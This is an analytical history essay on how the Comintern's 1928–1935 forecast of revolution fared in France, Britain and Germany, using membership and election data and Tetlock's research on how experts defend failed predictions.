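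Police action makes the turnout an imperfect measure of opinion, since frightened sympathisers may have stayed at home. But the day disappointed the Comintern elsewhere too. Fritz Heckert of the KPD conceded that workers in large factories had joined the strike "only here and there". In October the Comintern's journal attributed the disappointing result to the party masses' not yet grasping the significance of the mass political strike, rather than to an error in the forecast. The French leaders congratulated themselves on forcing the government to put Paris under a state of siege, and began to treat the number of arrests as a sign of success. When barricades went up in Roubaix during a textile strike in June 1931, the party's secretary, Maurice Thorez, described them as a continuation of those in Berlin in 1919.

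### Trotsky's rule and his own forecasts

Trotsky concluded from the French case that a party has to predict in order to act, but should treat its prediction as a "working hypothesis" and change its tactics when events depart from it. He listed press circulation, attendance at meetings, demonstrations, strikes and elections as indicators of workers' mood, and elsewhere he added party membership. The party had to work out which way these were moving and why, and then consider them together with the state of the economy. Meanwhile, it should stay ready for events to move either quickly or slowly.

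This is good advice for anyone whose plans depend on an uncertain date. But Trotsky did not say how far an indicator had to move before the party changed course, and he applied the rule only to tactics. He assumed that the working class was moving towards revolution over the whole epoch, and named no evidence that would change his mind.

His own forecasts have a mixed record. In late December 1929 he listed four possible results of the Wall Street crash, without saying how likely each was: a deep American slump that would reach Europe later, a short depression followed by recovery, a European upturn as money left New York, and something in between. The first was roughly right, but a list that broad was almost certain to include something close to the actual outcome. Varga took more of a risk that month by calling the crash the forerunner of an economic crisis.

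Trotsky made firmer predictions about politics. He predicted that when a slump came, the Comintern's leaders would say it had fully justified them, and he compared them to someone who predicts a solar eclipse every day until one occurs. In January 1930 he also wrote that communists might soon need agreements with social democrats against fascism in Austria and Germany, and that the Comintern would eventually reverse its line, which it did only after Hitler had taken power.

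Trotsky also gave a rough date for a revolutionary situation. Maurice Chambelland, a leader of the opposition inside the CGTU, expected capitalism to stay stable for another thirty or forty years. Trotsky answered that a revolutionary situation might follow the first revival of struggle in only a tenth or a fifth of forty years, or four to eight years. In 1936, about eight years after strikes had begun to recover, France had its first general strike movement, with nearly two million strikers at its height. It followed the election victory of the Popular Front, an alliance of communists, socialists and liberals, and Vie publique's *Chronologie du droit de grève en France de 1791 à nos jours* attributes it to unemployment and the economic crisis. Trotsky was about right on the date of an upsurge, but the strikes ended in higher wages and paid holidays, and the capitalist state survived.

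Trotsky's forecasts about the Second World War were much worse. In October 1938, soon after his followers had founded the Fourth International as a rival to the Comintern, he told them that millions would follow its programme within ten years. In September 1939 he wrote that he firmly believed the war would provoke a workers' revolution, which would also overthrow Stalin's bureaucracy. A Soviet agent murdered him in 1940. By 1948 the Fourth International was still a collection of tiny groups, no workers' revolution had succeeded in the West, and Stalin was more powerful than before the war. Trotsky had at least written in the 1939 article that if the working class proved unable to take power, Marxists would have to recognise that the socialist programme was a utopia. He had checked Molotov's claims about France against ten years of figures, but he based his forecasts of revolution mainly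 on theory and the memory of 1917.

### The British party under class against class

The British strike figures supported the Comintern's claim more than the French ones did. The number of workers in strikes and lockouts rose from 124,000 in 1928 to 533,000 in 1929, and stayed above 300,000 in each of the next three years. The British party gained little from this at first. Worley (2000), in *The Communist International, The Communist Party of Great Britain*, puts its membership at 11,127 in December 1926, after the general strike, and at 2,555 in November 1930. Contemporaries could follow the decline in *Pravda* and the British press, from which Edgar Hardcastle, a socialist from a rival party, collected the membership figures in 1931. His figures included an estimate from the party's own Tyneside committee, which thought the official totals were too high.

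Historians have often blamed class against class for the collapse in British party membership. Thorpe, in *The Membership of the Communist Party of Great Britain, 1920–1945*, used party records in Moscow and Manchester to show that membership had already fallen back to its level before the 1926 general strike when the Comintern introduced the tactic in February 1928. Many who joined during the miners' lockout of 1926 had drifted away after the miners lost. This partly clears the tactic of blame, but it is a problem for the forecast, because members were already leaving the British party when the Comintern decided that workers were moving left.

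At the general election of May 1929, the party's 25 candidates won 50,000 votes, an average of 2,000 each. Ian Birchall counts 26 communists who stood for Parliament between 1921 and 1928, only four of whom received fewer than 5,000 votes. The comparison is uneven because some of those earlier candidates had stood for Labour and had the support of its voters, but the new tactic required communists to give up that support. In the seats it fought, the party's average share of the vote rose from 5.3 per cent in 1929 to 7.5 per cent in 1931, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *CPGB History*. By then the Labour government had collapsed and its prime minister had formed a coalition with the Conservatives. This gave the communists an excellent opportunity, but the coalition won the 1931 election by a landslide.

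Some British leaders had doubted the theory of radicalisation from the start. In November 1929 the ECCI wrote to the party and blamed its failure to lead the masses mainly on "right-wing mistakes" by the party and its leadership. A congress the following month dropped several of the old leaders, and Harry Pollitt, who had supported the new line, became general secretary.

Worley disputes, for Britain, what a review in Reviews in History describes as the usual view among historians, that the Third Period was a disaster from start to finish and that Moscow imposed it. He notes that union leaders had called off the general strike, that Labour and the unions were expelling communists or limiting their influence, and that union leaders opened talks with employers about industrial peace in January 1928. British communists could therefore conclude without Moscow's prompting that Labour had changed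 sides. Members in Manchester and Birmingham accepted the new line unanimously, and many wanted to take it further than the ECCI did. Communists had good reasons to be angry with Labour's leaders, but their anger is weak evidence of what millions of Labour voters wanted.

Worley also finds gains. Communists led the main movement of the unemployed and built a lively culture of their own, with street theatre and a cycling club in Leeds that rallied support for evicted tenants. Party membership rose from 2,756 to 7,478 in the second half of 1931. But this growth followed Pollitt's efforts, backed by the ECCI, to soften the line by working within the existing unions again and taking up everyday demands. In the Yorkshire woollen dispute of 1930, party organisers had pressed slogans such as "Hands off India" on workers trying to protect their pay. As the Society for the Study of Labour History's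 *Stalinism and ultra-leftism* (2022) points out, communists saw the theatre and the work among the unemployed as an aid to revolution, never as a substitute for it.

Worley and Thorpe conclude that the British party was largely "the master of its own fate". *Nina Ponomareva's Hats* (McIlroy and Campbell, 2002) argues that this understates the Comintern's control. The pressure that brought down the British leadership in 1929 supports that argument, but Pollitt later softened the line, which shows that a leader Moscow trusted had some freedom to adapt it.

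### The membership letter of April 1932

In April 1932, in the third year of the depression, the ECCI wrote to all its parties about their membership. Several were now growing. According to articles published with the letter, which Degras summarises, the Polish party had more than doubled since the start of 1931 and the Czechoslovak party had recruited 36,000 people that year. But most of the Polish recruits were peasants. The articles listed 6,300 members in the British party, of whom 49 per cent were unemployed and only 30 per cent worked in industry. In the American party, membership turnover exceeded 100 per cent.

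The Comintern needed factory workers, who could stop production, but the depression was mostly bringing it unemployed people, who could not strike. The ECCI told its parties that the main reason in all countries lay "not outside but within the party itself", in poor plans and methods of recruiting. Some of this criticism was fair. The Spanish party, for example, had turned away hundreds of applicants because it had run out of membership cards. But by mainly blaming the parties in every country, the ECCI dismissed the possibility that employed workers feared losing their jobs or did not want a revolution. The articles also said that parties were growing where a revolutionary crisis was developing, as in Germany and Poland, but admitted that this growth was spontaneous and owed little to systematic party work.

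## Germany, 1929–1933: the economic crisis came and the revolution did not

The Comintern's forecast had its best chance of coming true in Germany. The country had the largest communist party outside the Soviet Union, and its recovery after 1923 had depended on American loans. After the Wall Street crash, American lenders withdrew their money, German companies and the government could no longer borrow, and the country fell into the worst slump of any large European economy.

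### The Depression in Germany

German industrial production fell by about 40 per cent, according to *The Course of the Great Depression (1929-34)* in GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents. The document's index of industrial goods falls further, from 103 in 1929 to 46 in 1932 (1928 = 100). Output of capital goods, such as machinery, fell to 35. Unemployment rose from 3.3 million in early 1930 to nearly 5 million a year later and 6.1 million in early 1932, according to Facing History's *Hard Times Return*.

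People who kept their jobs lost much less. Prices fell along with pay, so real wages in 1932 were only 13 per cent below their 1928 level. The slump therefore divided German workers into the employed, who were afraid of losing their jobs, and the unemployed.

### How Germans voted

The table shows each party's percentage of the vote in elections to the Reichstag, the national parliament. The figures come from the Bundestag's *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*. The combined column adds the communist and social democratic shares.

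| Election | KPD | SPD | KPD and SPD combined | Nazis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 10.6 | 29.8 | 40.4 | 2.6 |
| September 1930 | 13.1 | 24.5 | 37.6 | 18.3 |
| July 1932 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 36.2 | 37.4 |
| November 1932 | 16.9 | 20.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| March 1933 | 12.3 | 18.3 | 30.6 | 43.9 |

The last of these elections took place five weeks after Hitler became chancellor, amid Nazi intimidation, and the Bundestag's *Wahlen in der Weimarer Republik* describes it as only partly democratic.

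The KPD gained votes at every Reichstag election up to November 1932. Its total rose from 3.3 million in 1928 to almost 6 million (McDermott and Agnew 1996). But the SPD's share of the vote fell by more than the KPD's rose, so their combined share fell by about three percentage points during the worst depression in German history.

The largest shift in votes was elsewhere. Between 1928 and July 1932, the combined vote share of the liberals, the conservative nationalists and the many small parties fell from about 42 per cent to 10 per cent, while the Nazis gained 35 percentage points. The Catholic parties held steady.

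National totals don't show who switched, and because the ballot was secret, there is no record of how individual shopkeepers or unemployed miners voted. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, estimated how different groups voted by combining election results from 681 districts with census figures on work and religion. The district totals limit the possible answers. If a district had 635 Nazi voters and 247 domestic workers, then between 0 and 247 domestic workers voted Nazi. A statistical model then estimated the most likely figures within these limits.

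King and colleagues found that every group swung towards the Nazis, most strongly the people they call the working poor, such as small shopkeepers, small farmers and domestic workers, especially in Protestant areas. The unemployed swung least, and when they chose a radical party they preferred the communists. These estimates rely on occupations recorded in 1933 for elections going back to 1924, but they fit the national totals well. They suggest that the Depression drove people to the communists, but mainly those who had already lost their jobs.

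### Which steps held and which failed

The economic breakdown that was supposed to begin the revolution had come in full. The next step, in which workers would turn against the existing order, happened only in part. Voters did turn against the republic. After the July 1932 election, the Nazis and the KPD together held 319 of the 608 seats in the Reichstag, enough to block any government. But most of these voters had moved to the right. The Comintern had predicted that people would become more radical and had assumed they would move left. It had foreseen part of the danger, saying in its 1928 theses that capitalists would use the discontent of the lower middle class to build a reactionary mass movement. But it treated such a movement as an instrument of the capitalists and gave little thought to what would happen if the movement outgrew the workers' parties.

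The third step failed because too few workers followed the communists. Even at its peak the KPD won only one vote in six, and its members were poorly placed to lead a revolution. *The KPD and the NSDAP* (Daycock, 1980), a study of the party's relations with the Nazis, puts its membership at 133,000 in January 1930. The party recruited 143,000 people that year but had only 180,000 members at the end of it, so about 96,000 must have left. Another 210,000 joined in 1931, yet Daycock finds no lasting gain by the start of 1932. McDermott and Agnew think membership may have reached 360,000 by the end of that year. If both accounts are right, the party doubled in size during 1932 and had little time to train most of its new members.

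About 85 per cent of KPD members were unemployed at the end of 1931, and a year later only 11 per cent worked in factories. The party could organise the unemployed around welfare payments and evictions, and unemployed members fought the Nazis in the streets, but they could not shut down the railways or the power stations. The crisis thus helped the KPD mobilise workers, as the Comintern had forecast, but made it harder for those workers to carry out a revolution.

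Some party workers saw this. At a meeting in 1932, party secretary Isidor Piontek described the KPD as a "giant facade" that was hollow inside. He said its union organisation had talked a lot and done nothing, workers did not read its factory papers, and most comrades were too lazy and cowardly to go to work, let alone strike. He was probably exaggerating to shame his audience, but Daycock found reports of other meetings where people left early or jeered the speakers.

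The KPD never tried to seize power. In February 1930 Manuilsky told a meeting of the ECCI's leaders that stabilisation was collapsing but that there was not yet a revolutionary situation, and in 1931 the Comintern warned the KPD against "revolutionary impatience". McDermott and Agnew attribute this caution partly to Soviet foreign policy, since the Soviet Union wanted good relations with Germany and feared that a rising there would cause a war. They also think the Comintern had reluctantly realised how weak most of its parties were. The forecast of revolution therefore stayed in the resolutions after the people responsible for it had stopped expecting a revolution soon, and it still determined whom the communists treated as their main enemy.

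### Why the KPD's growth looked like confirmation

A German communist in 1932 had better reasons for confidence than his comrades in France or Britain. The Comintern had predicted an economic crisis, and it had come. It had also predicted that workers would leave the SPD for the KPD, and at every election some did. By November 1932 the KPD was only 3.5 percentage points behind the SPD, and its support had peaked while it was denouncing social democrats as fascists. Anyone who suggested that the Comintern's line was failing had to explain these results.

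The KPD's electoral gains were weaker evidence of a coming revolution than they seemed, because people who expected no revolution would have predicted much the same. Voters commonly punish governing parties in a slump, and King and colleagues argue that the Weimar elections largely followed this pattern. The SPD led the government until March 1930 and then tolerated the next one, so it was likely to lose votes to an opposition party that promised jobs and relief. To support the forecast of revolution, the KPD needed gains that a protest vote could not explain, such as growing strength in the factories or a rising total vote for the left. By the end of 1930, the figures for both were already discouraging.

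Communist writers also counted the Nazis' gains in their own favour. When the Nazis did well in the local elections of 1929, these writers called the defeat of "Social Fascism" the main result. After the September 1930 election, in which the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107, *Pravda* wrote that millions of people had awakened from their "political winter's sleep". Remmele reasoned that passive voters who supported the old capitalist parties had been the greatest obstacle to revolution, and that these people were no longer passive. Six and a half million of them were "temporarily with the Nazis", but he still considered the election a turning point.

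Daycock warns against dismissing this too easily. Some Nazi supporters were hostile to capitalism, and it was not foolish to think that the KPD could compete for them. The party tried to do so in August 1930 with a programme that called for a "Soviet Germany" but also, as GHDI notes, denounced the Treaty of Versailles and the Young Plan. If Remmele was right, Nazi voters should soon have started to come over to the KPD in large numbers. Instead, the Nazi share of the vote doubled again by July 1932.

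The November election of that year produced the only result that resembled his prediction. The Nazis lost 4.3 percentage points and the KPD gained 2.3. Even this is doubtful evidence. The conservative nationalists gained 2.8 points, the SPD lost 1.2 and turnout fell, so the KPD's new voters may well have come from the SPD.

### Social fascism in practice

The doctrine of social fascism made some sense if the forecast was right. If the crisis was going to make workers revolutionary whatever anyone did, the main remaining obstacle was their loyalty to the SPD, which had more members than the KPD and far more influence in the unions. The KPD should then attack the SPD first, and it had no reason to ally with a party whose supporters were about to desert. But if revolution was a distant prospect, the KPD had reason to ally with the SPD, because the SPD was the largest organised defender of the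 democracy in which the KPD could hold meetings, print newspapers and stand for election.

The social democrats' behaviour made the doctrine easier to believe, most clearly when the Berlin police attacked the May Day demonstration of 1929. Counts of the dead vary, but McDermott and Agnew give more than thirty, with 194 people injured and 1,228 arrested. A month later the KPD's congress declared that social democracy was actively preparing a fascist dictatorship. The party's "conciliators" blamed Thälmann's leadership for calling people onto the streets without preparation, but the congress dismissed their criticism.

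Soviet foreign policy gave another reason to attack the SPD. The SPD wanted Germany to work with France and Britain, which the Soviet leaders feared would draw Germany into a hostile alliance. McDermott and Agnew think this did more than anything else to inflame the language of social fascism. Daycock shows that the KPD concentrated on railways, metalworks and chemical plants because they would matter in a war against the Soviet Union. The forecast was therefore only one reason for the tactics, and Stalin might have wanted some of them without it. But it gave ordinary members a reason to think that fighting the SPD would bring socialism to Germany.

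The doctrine blurred the difference between a bad government and a Nazi one. The KPD described the conservative chancellors Heinrich Brüning and Franz von Papen as already introducing fascism, and in a 1932 text the party argued that Hitler could not govern any differently from Brüning. In February 1932 Thälmann told the KPD's central committee that nothing would be more disastrous than to overestimate "Hitler-fascism". The resolution of the ECCI's spring 1931 plenum mentioned Hitler briefly and devoted pages to the crimes of social democracy. The KPD once even instructed its organisation for schoolchildren to throw young "Social Fascists" out of the playgrounds.

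Many members did not behave as the resolutions required. Communists fought the Nazis almost daily and provided most of the physical resistance to them. From 1929 the party told members to hit fascists wherever they met them, but it withdrew the slogan as the Nazis grew because it interfered with winning over Nazi supporters. The party's defence groups were unsure whether their job was to protect workers' districts or to recruit from rival parties. Daycock records that these groups refused entry to members of a communist splinter group while welcoming Nazis. LaPorte (1998), in *The German Communist Party in Saxony 1924-1933*, questions recent historians' suggestion that the membership had largely welcomed the ultra-left policy.

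The Communist leaders could have dropped the slogan in a day, but they lost time and trust each year they kept it. After three years of being called fascists, social democrats had little reason to trust a sudden offer of friendship.

### Separate unions and the Prussian referendum

The Comintern's trade union policy followed from the same expectation. If every strike could grow into a fight for power, union leaders who settled for a wage rise were an obstacle, and communists had to lead strikes without them. The KPD built a Revolutionary Trade Union Opposition (RGO in German), which increasingly acted as a rival union. It also ran its own candidates for factory councils.

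The established unions responded by withdrawing union rights from communists, which left them unprotected when employers looked for people to dismiss. Older social democratic workers sometimes quietly went along with the dismissal of younger communists. The RGO lost members almost as fast as it gained them and was weakest in the large factories, where a political strike would have mattered most.

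It is hard to say how much of this the policy caused. Many communists were out of work even before the Depression, and employers would have dismissed militants in any case. But the policy removed what protection they had when they most needed it. In better times the KPD could have undone the damage by going back to the established unions, as Pollitt began to do in Britain, but with six million people unemployed, a communist who had lost his factory job was unlikely to get it back.

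In 1931 the Nazis and other nationalists campaigned for a referendum to dissolve the parliament of Prussia, by far the largest German state, where the SPD led the government. The KPD at first refused to take part, apparently with Manuilsky's support. In July Stalin and Molotov overruled the German leaders and ordered them to join the campaign. The referendum failed in August and the Prussian government stayed in office, so the immediate damage was mainly to the KPD's reputation. Trotsky called the affair "the sheerest adventurism". Social democrats took it as proof that communists would side with the Nazis against them. The KPD and the Nazis worked together again in November 1932, in a strike by Berlin transport workers.

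Communists could argue that the SPD government in Prussia employed the police who had shot at them in 1929. Even so, the campaign against it made sense only if the government's fall would have helped the KPD more than it helped the Nazis, who were already the larger party by August 1931.

### The belief that the Nazis would not last

The KPD's most dangerous prediction was that the Nazi movement could not hold together, because it promised its poorer supporters an end to capitalism while serving the interests of big business. In internal directives, the KPD told frightened members that the Nazis were about to disintegrate. It said that bringing the SPD to the edge of defeat had taken ten years, but that the same could be done to the Nazis in months.

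Many communists extended this reasoning to a Nazi government. If fascism was the last resort of a dying system, Hitler could only delay the revolution briefly, and might even hasten it by destroying people's remaining faith in the SPD and in parliament. The historian Teddy Uldricks, whom McDermott and Agnew cite, thinks this is why neither Stalin nor the KPD's left was much alarmed by the prospect of Nazi rule. Robert Tucker argues instead that Stalin knowingly accepted the destruction of German communism in return for a deal with a nationalist Germany. Uldricks points out that the Soviet Union sought alliances against Hitler after 1933, which fits a miscalculation by Stalin better than a plan to work with Germany.

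The belief was itself a forecast of timing, and it had an obvious weakness, since Mussolini had taken power in Italy in 1922 and still held it ten years later. Comintern writers, including Togliatti and Clara Zetkin, had studied how Italian fascism built a mass following, but after 1928 the Comintern ignored most of their findings. The KPD had also dismissed the Nazis as finished in the mid-1920s, after their failed putsch, and the Nazis had recovered.

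President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The Nazis arrested thousands of communists after the Reichstag fire at the end of February, outlawed the KPD, and destroyed the SPD and the unions within months. The encyclopedia article *Communist Party of Germany* states that the Nazis executed 30,000 communists and sent 150,000 to concentration camps between 1933 and 1939. In March 1933, with the terror under way, the SPD and KPD still won a combined 30.6 per cent of the vote. GHDI's *1933 Election Campaign* describes the KPD's loss as comparatively small under the circumstances, but electoral support could no longer protect the party.

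While it remained legal, the KPD could have recovered from a foolish slogan, a bad union policy or a lost referendum. But it was wrong about how long a Nazi government would last, and that government destroyed the party before it could try anything else. The leaders therefore needed to be far surer of this prediction than of any other, yet they had the least evidence for it.

### Could a united front have stopped Hitler?

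From 1930 Trotsky argued that the KPD should join the SPD in resisting the Nazis, though he still regarded social democracy as an enemy in the long run. He wanted practical agreements on defence and joint action, with each party keeping its own programme and its right to criticise the other. He wrote that a Nazi victory would be a catastrophe for the German working class and would make war against the Soviet Union inevitable. He was right about the consequences, but it is harder to judge whether his proposal would have worked.

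The election results give it some support. In November 1932 the two parties together won 37.3 per cent of the vote, against 33.1 per cent for the Nazis. Hitler based his claim to the chancellorship on leading the largest party in parliament, and a single workers' bloc would have been larger.

But this assumes that every voter would have followed their party into the bloc, when many social democrats disliked communism and some communists had left the SPD in disgust. The bloc also would not have produced a government. The KPD and SPD had 221 of the 584 seats and needed the Catholic parties' 90 for a majority, and it is hard to imagine Catholic politicians governing with the KPD. Hindenburg, who chose the chancellor, was a conservative general and did not want to appoint a socialist.

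The stronger case for a united front concerns strikes and self-defence. Together, the parties had millions of supporters, the SPD's unions still had members in essential industries, and both parties had organisations trained for street fighting. Hindenburg and his advisers might have hesitated to appoint Hitler if the parties had made clear they would resist a Nazi government together. But a general strike is a desperate measure when six million people are looking for work, and the Nazis' stormtroopers had better equipment and more money. McDermott and Agnew doubt that the workers' parties could have won without support from other social groups, and argue that the Depression had gravely weakened the labour movement regardless of what the Comintern did.

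Any agreement also faced serious obstacles. Communists still blamed the SPD for the murders of Luxemburg and Liebknecht, and the killings of May 1929 gave a younger generation its own grievance. But Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century (2017), a socialist group, points out that the SPD remained the biggest workers' party throughout the republic, so most workers evidently did not think these events unforgivable. Differences in daily life reinforced the split. Social democrats were more likely to have skilled jobs and decent housing, while communists lived in the poorest districts and queued at the welfare office.

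The SPD's leaders were partly to blame. They distrusted the KPD as an agent of Moscow and rarely showed much interest in working with it. The SPD's defence organisations forbade their members to join communist-led actions against the Nazis. The party's main strategy was to support any government that kept Hitler out, as the "lesser evil". It therefore tolerated Brüning's spending cuts and his rule by emergency decree, and it backed Hindenburg in the presidential election of 1932. Hindenburg won with 53.0 per cent to Hitler's 36.8 and Thälmann's 10.2, and less than ten months later he made Hitler chancellor.

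The communists had been right that Hindenburg was not a reliable barrier. When Papen removed the Prussian government by decree in July 1932, the SPD challenged him in court but did not call a general strike. Harsch's *German Social Democracy and the Rise of Nazism* describes the Nazis outmanoeuvring the SPD at every level.

Even so, the KPD rejected chances to find out whether cooperation was possible. According to the encyclopedia article *1930 German federal election*, the SPD suggested in November 1931 that the parties work together, and Thälmann refused. Weeks earlier, Stalin had treated such proposals as tricks in an open letter. In spring 1932 the KPD launched an "Anti-Fascist Action" aimed at social democratic workers. Many local branches took it up eagerly, but Thälmann later reprimanded the Berlin leadership for going too far. On some streets, rival groups of communists and social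 democrats walked close together to discourage Nazi attacks. About 1.3 million people who voted for Thälmann in the first round of the presidential election did not vote for him in the second, and the KPD partly blamed this loss on the appeal of the "lesser evil".

Outside Germany, communists in northern Bohemia softened their line during a miners' strike in April 1932, and social democratic union officials joined them. At the ECCI's plenum that autumn, the Czechoslovak leader Josef Guttmann drew on the strike to criticise the KPD's narrow idea of the united front. His party expelled him the following year. The Bohemian case shows that the hostility between communists and social democrats was not fixed, although a local strike is much easier to unite around than the defence of a republic that communists wanted to overthrow.

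Stögbauer and Komlos (2004), in *Averting the Nazi Seizure of Power*, propose a way of stopping Hitler that needed no agreement on the left. They estimated how unemployment affected the Nazi vote in each of 830 districts, and found that it raised the vote in some and lowered it in others. They then simulated a government that subsidised jobs in the first group and funded the subsidies by taxing employment in the second. This moved jobs between districts without raising overall public spending. They found that it could have kept the Nazis from becoming the largest party.

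Stögbauer and Komlos's finding is consistent with the evidence that the unemployed themselves preferred the communists. When a factory closes, local shopkeepers lose customers and people still in work fear they will be next, so unemployment can raise the Nazi vote among people who have jobs. But the estimate for each district rests on only five elections, and the policy would have required ministers to know in advance where unemployment helped the Nazis. Stögbauer and Komlos also doubt that the government had the will to carry it out. Their work is most useful as a reminder that others besides the KPD and SPD could have changed the outcome.

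A united front would probably have improved the chances of keeping Hitler out, though the obstacles were large and success was far from certain. It was still worth trying, because the KPD could have stopped attacking the SPD and offered joint defence without giving up its programme. If the SPD had refused, the KPD would have been no worse off than it was in January 1933. The KPD's leaders refused to try largely because they expected social democracy to collapse first.

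## 1933–1935: how the forecast was defended, dropped and later explained

By the end of March 1933 the KPD was illegal and Thälmann was in prison. On 1 April the ECCI's Presidium, the smaller committee that acted for it between plenums, heard a report on Germany from Fritz Heckert and adopted a resolution. In the translation Degras prints, the Presidium declared that the KPD's policy had been "completely correct", both before Hitler took power and when he did.

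### The resolution of 1 April 1933

The Presidium blamed the SPD, saying it had divided the working class since 1918 and had refused to join the general strikes the KPD called when Papen removed the Prussian government and when Hitler became chancellor. Some of this was fair. But the Presidium also cited a Reichstag speech of 23 March by the SPD's leader, Otto Wels, as an admission that his party had brought Hitler to power. Wels was speaking against the law that made Hitler a dictator. With the communists already shut out, the SPD was the only party to vote against the law.

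The Presidium cited Lenin to explain why the KPD had not fought. He had written that a rising could succeed once the ruling classes had worn themselves out in quarrels, the middle parties had disgraced themselves, and workers had begun to want bold revolutionary action. In the English text published by The Communist International, the Presidium's resolution described these conditions as having existed in Germany only "in an embryonic state", yet it began by describing a revolutionary crisis that was "rapidly maturing". Germany was then in its fourth winter of depression, about six million people were unemployed, and the KPD had just won its highest vote ever. If the conditions for revolution were still embryonic, the Comintern needed to explain what could bring them about.

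The Presidium said that Hitler's open dictatorship would destroy workers' faith in democracy and free them from the SPD's influence, and that it therefore "accelerates the rate of Germany's development towards proletarian revolution". It considered the calm in Germany temporary. *Pravda* had already argued in November 1932 that fascist terror would make the KPD grow faster, so Communists did not invent this argument to excuse the defeat, but they now had to rely on it entirely.

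The resolution contains more predictions that a reader could check within a year or two than the 1928 theses did. The Presidium said that there was no prospect of a serious fall in unemployment, that the government would have to reverse a small increase in unemployment benefit, and that Hitler was leading Germany to economic catastrophe. But registered unemployment fell to about two and a half million by the summer of 1934. The Nazis left some people out of the count, but the recovery was real. The Presidium did better on foreign affairs, where it expected Hitler to defy the Treaty of Versailles and try to absorb Austria, and thought this would greatly increase the danger of war.

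In the factory committee elections of April 1933, the social democratic unions won 73.4 per cent of the vote, the Nazis 11.7 per cent and the communists 4.9 per cent. The authorities then ended such elections. German factory workers were evidently resisting Nazism, but most did so by voting for the social democratic unions, which the Comintern believed they were about to abandon. The union leaders had earned some of the Comintern's contempt by offering to accept state supervision under Hitler, but their members had still not gone over to the communists.

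### The Thirteenth Plenum, December 1933

During 1933 the Comintern's statements about Germany grew more confident while the KPD grew weaker. In October the KPD's leadership announced that the dictatorship was trembling before the growth of communism. When Trotsky argued that counter-revolution was taking a firmer hold in Germany, a writer named Schudel replied in the Comintern's press that, if so, "we would have to get ready for many years of fascist rule". Schudel meant this as an objection to Trotsky, much as Molotov and Remmele had rejected Varga's findings in 1929 because of what they would imply.

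The ECCI met in December for its thirteenth and last plenum. The theses it adopted, published in the Communist International's *Theses and Decisions*, describe the world as "closely approaching a new round of revolution and wars". As evidence, they cite unrest including strikes in the United States and Poland and barricades during a Romanian railway strike. There was much less unrest to report in Germany, but the ECCI still counted Germany as support for the forecast, on the grounds that the workers' hatred there was growing "in less open forms".

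The theses were more careful than the speeches of 1929 in stating that revolution would not advance by itself and that its timing would depend on how many workers were prepared to fight. Wilhelm Knorin, a senior Comintern official, conceded that no country was yet in a directly revolutionary situation, but added that great revolutionary events could happen quite unexpectedly and that Germany was closer to revolution than any other country. The Japanese delegate Okano, unusually, gave a date. Citing a new direct telephone link between Tokyo and the capital of Manchuria as evidence, he predicted that Japan would attack the Soviet Union in 1934, but no attack came that year.

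The delegates also heard reports that fitted the forecast badly. Piatnitsky said that only 16 of the 72 parties represented were legal and another 7 semi-legal. A KPD delegate using the name Richter said the party's central committee lost touch with the districts for weeks at a time. He also said the KPD had believed Hitler would not dare to ban it, or that a ban would soon lapse, as in 1923. Wilhelm Pieck, who reported for the KPD, made armed insurrection its central slogan but admitted that so far there had been only small, partial strikes. Trotsky had asked how a party that could not keep Hitler from power was going to overthrow him now that he controlled the state. Kuusinen dismissed Trotsky's view of Germany as his "Horst Wessel song", after the Nazi anthem.

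The plenum also dealt with people who took the defeat more seriously. Remmele now held that the working class had suffered its greatest defeat since 1914 and that an epoch of fascism had begun. He also thought the KPD should have taken up arms in January to save its honour, which would probably have got many of its members killed for nothing. In its theses, the plenum condemned him and Heinz Neumann as right opportunists, even though Remmele had wanted an uprising, and called it "a right opportunist error" not to see that a revolutionary crisis was maturing faster. Both men recanted and later died in Stalin's purges. Guttmann, the Czechoslovak critic of the KPD, had refused an invitation to Moscow because he did not want "to be forced into silence for years".

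Even people who welcomed a change of policy had to deny that there was one. On 5 March the ECCI had told its parties to propose joint action to social democratic leaders, and had offered to suspend attacks on their organisations while the action lasted. Humbert-Droz had correctly called this an important change in tactics, but at the plenum he apologised for a "grave relapse" into his errors of 1928. Knorin told the delegates, "We have not had occasion to revise our views on any point," and every vote was unanimous.

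### Right but early

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (1998) reports two studies of how experts on world politics use "what if" arguments about history to defend their beliefs. In the first, experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their theory of the past, which Tetlock calls the "I was not almost wrong" defence. In the second, experts whose forecasts had failed accepted claims that the predicted event had nearly happened, which let them say they had been almost right. Experts who disliked ambiguity and preferred simple explanations did both more often. In his later book *Expert Political Judgment*, summarised by the investment-research firm CXO Advisory, Tetlock adds two more defences, bad luck and being "off on timing". He also compares how far experts changed their beliefs after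 a failure with how far the rules of probability required them to.

The April resolution contains both halves of the "what if" pattern. The Presidium claimed that if the social democrats had joined a general strike, peasants and the lower middle class would have come over to the workers' side, so the forecast had nearly come true. But when critics suggested that an earlier alliance with the SPD might have stopped Hitler, Heckert answered that this would have meant defending the Brüning government and the union bureaucrats who had brought Hitler to power. The communists had about equally little evidence that cooperation would have worked on their own terms and that it could not have worked on any others.

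Being "off on timing" is a good defence of a forecast if the earlier steps have happened and the forecaster will name a new date. Suppose an estate agent says a flat will sell in June. If by the end of the month the buyer has a mortgage and a date in August for getting the keys, the agent was right but early. If nobody has come to see the flat, the agent was wrong. By this standard, communists who expected an economic crisis in 1928 were right but about a year early.

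The forecast of revolution in Germany fails the same test. According to figures the Comintern prepared for its next congress, KPD membership fell to about 100,000 after Hitler took power. Unemployment was falling too. In January 1935 voters in the Saar, a German region then under the League of Nations, chose whether to rejoin Germany. The communists, who had by then agreed to act with the socialists against the Nazis, asked people to vote to keep the League's rule for the time being. About 47,000 did so, against 476,000 who voted for Germany. The Comintern's German-language weekly explained the result as a vote for Germany, not for Hitler. National feeling certainly mattered, but two years of Nazi rule next door had not turned many of these workers towards revolution.

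Unlike the experts Tetlock studied, a communist official in Moscow risked losing his freedom if he admitted a mistake. The Comintern's texts contain the arguments Tetlock describes, but readers cannot tell from them how many signatories were deceiving themselves and how many were protecting themselves.

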